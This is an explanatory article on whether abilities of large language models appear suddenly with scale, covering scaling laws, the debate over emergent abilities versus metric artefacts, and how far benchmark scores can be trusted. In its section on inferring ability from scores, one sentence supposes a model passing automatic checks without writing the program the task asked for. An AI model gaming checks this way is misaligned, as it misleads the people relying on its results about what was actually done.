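# Unexpected Abilities from Scaling, and How Far AI Benchmark Scores Can Be Trusted

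## What are benchmarks, scaling laws and emergent abilities?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting those numbers so that the formula gets better at predicting what comes next in a large collection of web pages, books and other writing. Networks trained only to do this can also translate, answer trivia questions and do some arithmetic. Larger networks do these things far better than small ones, and it has often been hard to predict which abilities a larger one would have.

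Claims about what a model can do rest mostly on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a research community must have adopted it as a shared standard. The practice dates to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted a way to check the large promises that had led it to fund a good deal of AI research. As Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, DARPA set concrete problems, released data for building systems, and graded the systems on data it had withheld from the builders.

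### From one question to a leaderboard

The benchmark LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced the model GPT-3, illustrates the format with a short example: "George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a", followed by a blank. The expected answer is presumably "bat". The metric, which is the rule that turns answers into a number, is accuracy. "Bat" earns 1 and any other word earns 0, even one that makes sense, such as "helmet". The benchmark score is the average over all the items. GPT-3 scored 86.4%, above the previous best of 68.0%, and so went to the top of the leaderboard, the public ranking of models by score.

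MMLU is a widely quoted set of 14,042 multiple-choice, exam-style questions. Each has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. To score GPT-3 on multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues computed the probability that the model assigned to each option, usually adjusted for the option's length, and counted the most likely one as its choice. The model did not have to write out an answer.

GPT-3's 86.4% on LAMBADA came from few-shot prompting, which means putting several solved examples before the new question in the text the model reads, without changing any of the model's adjustable numbers. With a single solved example, it scored 72.5%. Part of the reason for the lower score is that without enough examples, the text doesn't make it clear that the blank takes exactly one word, and a sensible longer continuation counts as wrong. The two scores differ by almost 14 points, but a leaderboard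 normally shows only one score per model.

Some results are reported as lengths of time instead of percentages. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation group METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

### Scale, loss and the scaling law

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3, the total is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.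 "Scale" covers parameters, training data and compute, since developers usually increase them together.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the one that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The model's loss is the average of these values over a long stretch of unseen text.

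Kaplan and colleagues trained a large number of models, the smallest with 768 parameters and the largest with 1.5 billion, and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. A formula of this kind is a scaling law:

loss = (c / N)^a, with a greater than 0

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and a are constants fitted to measurements. Kaplan and colleagues got c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³ and a ≈ 0.076 for fully trained models with ample data. With these values, the formula gives a loss of about 2.38 for a billion parameters and about 1.99 for ten billion. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the right next token therefore rises from about 9% to about 14%. This gain is modest for a tenfold increase because the exponent is small. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

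The ten-billion figure is an extrapolation beyond the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Similar extrapolations have done well. When Brown and colleagues extended the matching curve for compute by another factor of a hundred, the loss differed only slightly from the prediction. But the curve has to flatten eventually because text is never fully predictable, so the textbook version in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a constant below which loss cannot fall. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers usually fit these formulas while holding everything else fixed, and that both the constants and the shape of the curve may change with the network's design or the range of sizes.

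A scaling law predicts a model's loss but does not by itself predict its score on any task. Loss is an average over all the tokens in the text, and any one skill affects very few of them. Suppose the answers to three-digit sums make up one token in a million, and a model goes from hopeless to perfect on them, cutting its loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. Its overall loss falls by 0.000005, too little to notice. Loss can also fall because the model has got better at spelling, style and common facts while its sums stay as bad as before. Brown and colleagues did find that lower loss went with higher scores across a broad range of tasks, but predicting the score on one particular task from a predicted loss requires a second formula that links the two for that task.

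Post-training weakens the link further. After the text-prediction stage, developers train the model again on worked examples, on human judgements of its answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This can greatly raise a task score without changing N.

### Emergent abilities

The idea of emergence came to machine learning from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything in nature obeys the same basic laws but denied that scientists could therefore work out the behaviour of large systems from those laws. His examples include superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. By his account, physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did. In his view, adding enough parts to a system changes it in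 kind and gives it properties that nobody would have guessed from the parts.

Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, applied this idea to AI, using "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale and "phase transition" for the cases where the change is sharp. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea into the definition that most later work uses. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays flat at the level of guessing, then rises well above it. Three-digit arithmetic in GPT-3 is one of their examples, though researchers dispute whether such jumps are more than an effect of the scoring.

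The "and so" in that definition is justified only if a forecaster has nothing to go on except the flat scores of smaller models. Someone with other measurements, such as the probability that each model gives to the right answer, might be able to predict an ability that those models lack. Similarly, water does not boil at 40, 60 or 80 degrees, but anyone who knows some physics can predict that it will at 100. An ability also doesn't have one fixed threshold. Wei and colleagues note that better training data could let it appear in a smaller model.

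People who study emergence in other sciences tend to find this definition odd. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a survey that runs from physics to sociology, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Unpredictability and discontinuity often accompany novelty, but McKenzie holds that nobody has shown either to be necessary or sufficient for it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want evidence from inside the network, such as a new way of compressing information. On either view, a benchmark curve is weak evidence of emergence, whether it is steep or smooth. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, agree that an abrupt curve is neither proof of emergence in Anderson's sense nor necessary for it. The debate over language models has nonetheless been mostly about benchmark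 curves.

### Abrupt, unpredicted or untrained

Calling a language model's ability unexpected can mean that it appeared abruptly as models grew, that nobody predicted it, or that nobody trained the model for it. These meanings are easy to confuse because the best-known example fits all three. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability that a Stanford report called "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". The ability also appeared abruptly in translation, where Steinhardt notes that the score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 5 to 25 between models of 100 million and 400 million parameters.

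Other abilities fit only some of the meanings of "emergent". In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At a certain network size, the most common result jumped. The jump was abrupt, but the networks had been trained only on addition, and earlier researchers had already shown that networks of this type can add numbers somewhat longer than those in their training.

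GPT-3's performance on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, is the opposite case. Brown and colleagues did not train it on the quiz itself, but the largest model still got 71.2% in the few-shot setting, ahead of systems that other researchers had trained for the quiz. Yet scores rose smoothly with size across their eight models, the smallest of which had 125 million parameters. The improvement was also not a complete surprise, since Brown and colleagues had built GPT-3 to test whether few-shot performance would keep growing with scale.

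Predictions can also fail when no ability appears suddenly or without training. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI found that the rate of progress over time increased on several measures of AI capability around 2024, when developers released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated later progress. The gains came in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers can apply reinforcement learning directly.

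"Nobody trained for it" is the most ambiguous of the three. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, observe that it could mean that the training data held nothing relevant, or only that the developers did not know what the data held. For example, ChatGPT produces plausible, though often illegal, chess moves. OpenAI may not have planned this, but the web is full of chess games. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no ability shown to be untrained in the strict sense, and they saw no way to show it for a model with undisclosed training data. The TriviaQA result is untrained only in the looser sense, because the facts were presumably somewhere in GPT-3's training text.

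### From a higher score to a greater ability

Whatever the kind of surprise, the evidence is usually a higher score, from which people conclude that the model can do more. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this inference as an argument with a missing premise. A measurement supports a conclusion only when combined with assumptions, and stronger conclusions need more assumptions.

Even the smallest useful conclusion from a benchmark score, that the model would score about as well on new questions of the same kind, requires three conditions. First, there must be enough questions. If a model gets 70% on a test of 100 questions, the chance selection of questions gives a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 0.4 on a test as long as MMLU. Second, the questions must be independent draws from the population they represent. Third, they must have played no part in building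 the model, which is hard to guarantee when the training data is a large share of the web. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compares this problem to judging students who prepared unequally for an exam. A worse model may score higher simply because its training prepared it more for the test.

Broader conclusions can go wrong in more ways. Suppose a model's score on a set of programming tasks rises from 60% in one version to 75% in the next. The new version may be better at programming, but the tasks, or close variants of them, may also have been in its training data. If some of the tasks are faulty, part of the score reflects agreement with the test's mistakes. The testers may have run the new version with a better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.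 Or the model may have passed the automatic checks without writing the program the task called for. Even if the gain is genuine, the tasks may be short, self-contained exercises, so "better at programming" overstates what improved, and a company maintaining twenty years of tangled code might see little benefit.

A score can also mislead by staying flat while the model improves. If a metric gives no credit for partly right answers, the score can stay at zero while the answers get steadily closer to correct. Scores near the maximum also have little room to rise. On MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, current methods already score about 99.87%, so a perfect digit reader would score only about 0.13 percentage points higher.

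## Did abilities appear suddenly with scale, or did the scoring make it look that way?

Three-digit addition is the standard example of an ability that language models seemed to gain all at once. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right sum less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. The paper compares this jump to a single day's weather, and the smooth fall in loss to a seasonal average, which is easier to predict.

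They gave two more examples. Gopher, a family of models from DeepMind, scored below 30% on MMLU, a little better than guessing, at every size under 6 billion parameters, and reached 60% at 280 billion. Google's program-writing models improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving a given problem in 6% of attempts with 68 billion parameters to 13% with 138 billion. This is the mildest jump of the three, since the score only doubled when the model's size did.

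### The wider collection of jumps

Wei and colleagues gathered dozens of further cases the same year, many from BIG-Bench. BIG-Bench is a collection of 204 tasks that 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed to test things they believed language models could not yet do. The tasks cover subjects from physics and software development to social bias and movie recommendations. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), the best models of 2022 averaged less than 20 on a scale where 100 means very good performance. GPT-4 later did about as well as people or better on 17 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of the more difficult tasks.

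One BIG-Bench task tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero on it until the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. LaMDA, a family of Google models, stayed near zero until 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations, about five times as much compute. On 14 other BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion scored close to chance.

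Wei and colleagues also sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand into those that improved smoothly, those that jumped and those on which every model failed. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped. A fairly low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks did, even though the famous examples came from that group.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also counts a prompting technique as emergent if it helps only large models. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt include the intermediate steps, so that the model writes out its own steps before answering. On mathematical word problems, this beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Smaller models did better when they answered directly.

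In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one solved example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, while comparing two pieces of text might need a network that can use context from both directions. PaLM later did better than chance without any such change. Its 540-billion-parameter version, which took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, improved greatly on the 62-billion version. GPT-3's failure was therefore poor evidence that more scale wouldn't help, even though its design offered a plausible explanation.

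Some of these graphs had very few points. In the MMLU comparison, the second-largest Gopher model had 7 billion parameters and the largest had 280 billion, so the graph can't show whether the score jumped or rose gradually between them. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a 2023 reply to critics, Wei grants that testing enough sizes in between might well show a smooth rise, but argues that the rise still couldn't have been predicted from the smaller models' flat scores.

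### How steady improvement can produce a jump

The BIG-Bench authors had noticed in 2022 that some leaps disappeared under metrics that give partial credit. In 2023 three Stanford researchers turned this observation into a formula and tested it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, begin with answers that are several tokens long. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with the same probability p, independently of the others. Under exact match, an answer earns 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. Then:

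expected exact-match score = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p)

If p, the chance of getting each token right, is 0.5, a model gets a whole five-token answer right 3% of the time. At 0.9 it does so 59% of the time, and at 0.99, 95%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 0.5 to 0.05. The same improvement looks like steady progress in the number of wrong tokens but like a late surge in the share of whole answers right.

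The scaling law links p to the size of the model. A token's loss is −ln p, so p = e^(−loss). If the loss on the answer's tokens follows the same kind of law as the loss on general text, (c / N)^a, then:

expected exact-match score = e^(−L × (c / N)^a)

The table shows this for a five-token answer, with c set to a billion and a to 0.5. These values are illustrative and do not come from any real model.

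| Parameters (N) | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right (p) | Chance that all five are right | Expected wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 3.16 | 4% | 0.00001% | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 97% | 85% | 0.2 |

On a graph with parameters on a logarithmic axis, the exact-match score stays near zero up to a billion parameters and then climbs. The loss falls by the same factor at every step along that axis, and nothing special happens to the model at a billion parameters.

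The formula also implies that, to reach a given exact-match score, a model needs L^(1/a) times as many parameters for an L-token answer as for a one-token answer. With a = 0.5, a five-token answer needs 25 times as many. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same factor for answers with several fields that must all be right. An ability can therefore seem to need a much larger model just because the task calls for a longer answer.

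Sudden jumps on multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation, because the answers are usually short. The score on these questions depends on whether the model gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.45 while a larger model gives it 0.55. The score for that question goes from 0 to 1, but the Brier score, which for a question like this is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, only improves from 0.30 to 0.20. The score on a whole benchmark jumps this way if the right option becomes the most probable one on many questions at about the same scale.

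Small tests make small models' scores look flatter than they are, because very low accuracy can show up as zero. The billion-parameter model in the table would answer 0.7% of questions correctly. On a test of 100 questions, it has roughly an even chance of getting none right. If it got none right, a reader would conclude that it lacks the ability. The 100-million-parameter model would need about seven million questions to be expected to get one right.

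Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are not exactly true, since errors are not independent and some tokens are harder than others. Their simple model still reproduces the shape of the published curves, which was their aim.

### Testing the explanation

If the metric causes the jump, scoring the same answers with a different metric should remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues had four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump for answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. The improvement looked smooth on this measure.

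They also wrote more test questions, to see whether the smaller models' scores were really zero. All four models did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is good evidence that the smaller models had some of the ability, but weaker evidence about how sharply accuracy rises with scale. Berti and colleagues object that the graph of these results has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. They also say that the supposedly smooth curves are irregular, and that there are no error bounds or statistical tests to show how well the formula fits. No model tested had between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the data are thinnest where accuracy rises most.

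For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published results. They surveyed the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench and asked which ones produced jumps. To find candidates, they used an "emergence score" that the BIG-Bench authors had devised:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change from one model size to the next)

The score is large when results change a lot overall but very little between most successive model sizes. It is negative if the lowest result comes from a larger model than the highest result does. By this measure, at most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence.

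According to Berti and colleagues, the cut-off was a score of 100, which they consider too strict. They give the example of four models of increasing size with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The results span 85 points, and the changes between them are 5, 10 and 70, so the median squared change is 100 and its square root is 10. The emergence score is 85 / 10 = 8.5, far below the cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump. Results of 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 90% would score 178, mainly because the first three are closer together, since the range is only slightly greater. The score depends much more on how flat the curve is before the jump than on how big the jump is.

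A strict cut-off makes emergence look rare, which favours the mirage argument. But Schaeffer and colleagues also did the count without it, using a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. On that list, jumps appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of those, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score, accounted for over 92% of the jumps. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is less clear how much the 92% proves, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics anyway, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

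Schaeffer and colleagues add that some jumps may be flukes. By their count, BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million, though these figures multiply to about 90,000. Either way, anyone who searches that many noisy curves for sudden rises will find some by chance.

LaMDA's outputs were public, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them with a different metric. They chose tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped with scale, and when they used the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared. This is the most direct test outside arithmetic, but by Berti and colleagues' count it covers only three tasks.

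Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they scored the networks by the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly for some cut-offs. They got similar jumps from networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a choice of metric can create a jump, but the evidence that it did so in language models has to come from the GPT-3 and BIG-Bench results.

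The paper concludes only that some claimed emergent abilities are probably products of the analysis, and it does not rule out that language models can have others. Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public, quoted in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### What the smooth measures track

In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already plotted the loss on the right answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped. In all six, the loss fell with scale even among the small models whose scores were no better than guessing. So both sides agree that the models were improving before their scores rose. Wei and colleagues still called the abilities emergent because they couldn't predict from the falling loss at what scale the score would jump.

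Loss can also fall without a model getting closer to the ability. On the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the wrong options as well as the right one, and it fell for both. They attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. For example, a model that knows nothing about a two-option question might pick an option at random and give it a probability of 0.99. Its average loss on the right answer would be 2.31. A second model that knows just as little but gives each option 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, only because it is less overconfident. The Brier score has the same weakness, improving from 0.49 to 0.25 in this example.

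In LaMDA, the losses for right and wrong options did not separate until about the scale where accuracy rose. This counts against the mirage argument, because it seems that the models could tell right answers from wrong ones on these tasks only at larger scales, and that the smooth loss curve partly reflected something else. However, the evidence covers only three tasks in one model family, and one of the tasks had only 32 questions.

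Token edit distance raises a similar doubt. Berti and colleagues give the example 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answers 2724 and 9723 are both one edit away from the correct answer, but the first is off by 7,000 and the second by 1. The researchers conclude that the metric rewards answers that look right more than answers that are close in value, and they doubt that it reflects reasoning.

The objection is only partly fair. The answer 2724 has the correct last three digits, which involve two carries, so the model that wrote it may have done most of the addition properly. Edit distance is a reasonable measure of how many columns are right, though a bad measure of how far off the total is.

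A stronger objection is that some digits need hardly any arithmetic. When the sum of two four-digit numbers has five digits, the first is always 1. A model that learns this and guesses the other four digits will get about 3.6 digits wrong on average, compared with 4.5 for one that guesses all five. Its edit distance improves even though it still can't add. Smooth improvement at the low end of the curve could come partly from the easy digits, with the hard ones improving later and perhaps more abruptly. To find out, a researcher would have to plot accuracy on each digit separately, against the number of carries it needs.

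### Jumps that remain under gentler scoring

Wei and colleagues had also tried giving partial credit. They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks that call for written answers, using every metric BIG-Bench provided for them, and found a jump under each one. The metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because BLEU and ROUGE can also change sharply when accuracy changes slightly. BLEU multiplies the overlap in single words by the overlaps in runs of two, three and four words, then takes a root, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. A run of four words matches only if all four are right, so the chance of a match is again p^L, with L = 4. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a small rise in the error rate per token made both metrics drop sharply. Berti and colleagues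 cite GPT-3's sudden improvement in translation as a jump under a continuous metric, but that metric was also BLEU.

For one of the three tasks, the metric can't fully explain the jump in score. The task asks the model to convert text between ordinary spelling and the International Phonetic Alphabet, the symbols that dictionaries use for pronunciation. Wei points out that the loss, which is supposed to be smooth, also has a large kink at the scale where the score jumps.

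Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested the question on a broader range of models, scoring 56 of them with a variant of the Brier score that depends only on the share of probability placed on the right option. On a set of questions in Persian from BIG-Bench, accuracy jumped but the new score rose smoothly, as it should if the mirage argument is right. On MMLU and BIG-Bench arithmetic, the new score still rose sharply.

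Wu and Lo then grouped the questions by difficulty. They found that as models got larger, performance on the easy questions improved, then declined, then improved again, while performance on the hard questions declined before improving. These opposite trends roughly cancelled out, keeping the average flat until performance on the easy questions began to improve again and the average rose sharply.

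One of the hard MMLU questions suggests why a larger model might do worse for a while. The model must complete a sentence that begins "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from", and the right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". The smaller models gave that option an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four, and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the sentence had said "does". Choosing that wrong answer takes some knowledge of physics, so a somewhat better model would choose it more often, until it also learned to account for the "doesn't".

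Wu and Lo's result partly supports both sides. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain the jump on MMLU, which remains under a continuous score. But when they split up the questions, they found a good deal of change within the flat part. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends this kind of check. It says a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes of metric, question subset and prompt, and if researchers have also looked for something inside the network that changes before the score does.

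The claim about chain-of-thought prompting is instead that one way of prompting overtakes another at a certain scale. Stretching or squeezing the vertical axis can't change where two curves cross, so it can't explain the crossing. But the crossing isn't evidence of a sudden change, because two smooth curves can cross.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of research on the insides of neural networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all. It cites Wu and Lo's results, as well as sharp transitions that researchers have seen in continuous measures during the training of a single model. The evidence supports this conclusion. The mirage argument works well for multi-digit arithmetic scored by exact match, the case it was built on, but less well for MMLU, and it fails for the phonetic alphabet task.

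### When only a fully correct answer will do

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a score can rise steeply while the quantity underlying it improves steadily, so a steep rise alone is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Wei accepts this for some tasks but thinks it matters little, because anyone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but no more useful, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary.

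*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares emergent abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from near zero to near certainty within a short period. Both measures are accurate, but the chance of clearing the hurdle is what matters to someone who has to get over it.

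The post argues that many real tasks are like this because they consist of steps that must all succeed. Suppose a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 8% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%. An employer would call the first model useless and might be astonished by the third, even though the change in reliability per step, from 95% to 99.9%, would look unremarkable on a graph.

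In principle, this employer could have predicted this by measuring the steps. But as the post points out, people often don't know how to break a task into simpler parts with predictable success rates, particularly before any model can do it. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said the abilities are still unpredictable in the sense that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. Wei agrees that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the all-or-nothing score, but in 2023 had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Such predictions are difficult because raising per-token accuracy to the power of L magnifies small errors. If someone forecasts 97% accuracy per token and the actual figure is 93%, they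 will expect the model to get 54% of 20-token answers fully right, but it will get only 23%.

All-or-nothing scoring is not always closest to real use, though. A translation with one clumsy word is still useful, and a half-finished program can save a programmer an afternoon. Failures also matter little when a computer can check the answers and the model can try again. If a model succeeds 3% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. For a user who can run that many attempts, the model had the ability well before its exact-match score rose noticeably above zero.

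The right metric therefore depends on how much more useful a model becomes as its score rises. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a dispute over whether the gap in AI capabilities between countries is growing or shrinking. Two closely related metrics can give opposite answers, and people often design metrics without asking how usefulness changes as scores rise. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly note, as a limitation of their work, that the best metric may depend on human preferences and that they knew of no study that had measured whether people's judgements of a model change gradually or all at once.

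## Can a model's training itself produce a sudden jump?

A less strict metric can smooth out some jumps, but two models of the same size, trained on the same data and scored the same way, can still get very different results because training involves chance. A network's parameters start as random numbers, the training examples come in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Most published scaling curves show only one run, with one seed, at each size, so readers can't tell how much of a rise is due to chance.

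### Success and failure at the same size

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size on long addition, using a different seed for every network. They trained another 250 of each size to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. A network could do well on the lengths it had trained on without having learned a procedure that works for longer ones.

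At many sizes, the addition networks' scores on the longer problems formed two clusters, one close to zero and one much higher. As the networks grew, the share that got more than 20% of the answers right increased gradually, and so did the average score of that group. But the most common score jumped from the lower cluster to the upper one.

The invented scores below show how this can happen. There are five runs at each of five sizes, and all scores are percentages.

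| Parameters | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D | Run E | Successful runs | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 2 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 1 of 5 | 6 |
| 2 million | 3 | 2 | 40 | 4 | 38 | 2 of 5 | 17 |
| 4 million | 4 | 61 | 60 | 58 | 5 | 3 of 5 | 38 |
| 8 million | 5 | 79 | 80 | 82 | 78 | 4 of 5 | 65 |
| 16 million | 95 | 94 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 5 of 5 | 95 |

Suppose a researcher can do only one run per size. With the runs in column A, the score stays at 5% or below until it leaps to 95% at the last size. With column C, it climbs steadily. With column E, it goes up, down and up again. Using the same seed doesn't give networks of different sizes related starting values, so the researcher could just as easily get any mixture of the columns. The steady climb and the leap at the last size each have about a 4% chance. In about 39% of cases, the curve falls from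 success to failure at least once, even though the number of successful runs across the columns rises by exactly one at every step.

The chance of success did not always change this smoothly in the real experiments. Among addition networks of a fixed width, highly successful runs appeared quite suddenly at three layers, which Zhao and colleagues take to be the minimum capacity for learning the procedure. Most runs succeeded only when the networks were larger. In the counting experiments, widening the networks lowered the chance of success over part of the range, so the average score fell as the networks grew, even though the successful ones kept improving.

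Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters, because over 40 digits it turns a small difference in accuracy per digit into a large difference in the score. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which has no cut-off, and still found the two clusters. Averaging the loss over all the tokens would have hidden a failure on a single digit.

### Repeating the experiment with language models

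Training a large language model from scratch dozens of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with two already trained Qwen2.5 models, of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in each model's last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole network again on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. They report 80 seeds per mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

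When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near 0%. At a 10% share, they split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more. Above a 20% share, all of them scored around 25% or better. The larger model already reached that level consistently at a 10% share.

A score near 0% on four-option questions is far worse than guessing. These models were failing to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split mostly reflects whether a model had relearned the format. It is therefore weak evidence that knowledge of law or chemistry arrives suddenly. The metric didn't cause the split, though, because the loss on MMLU also formed clusters. A distribution with a single peak would rarely look this uneven (p < 0.001), but the loss on the training data did have one smooth peak.

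Another experiment, this time with small networks trained from scratch, tested whether they could turn English statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Moving the first auxiliary instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both rules. Networks with three layers were right about 70% of the time, whatever the random seed. Networks with six layers applied one rule more consistently, so most were right every time, but some applied the wrong rule and were always wrong.

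### What changes inside the network

The developers of the Pythia language models saved 154 snapshots of each training run, so researchers can look for when an ability appears. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* for five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. In one task, the model sees a string of text, then the same string without its last token, which it must supply. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds.

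In the runs that succeeded, the model gave the right token a very low probability until the probability rose sharply between one snapshot and the next. Snapshots are mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. Probability has no cut-off, but a steady change in the model's internal scores can still look steep because the model exponentiates those scores to compute probabilities.

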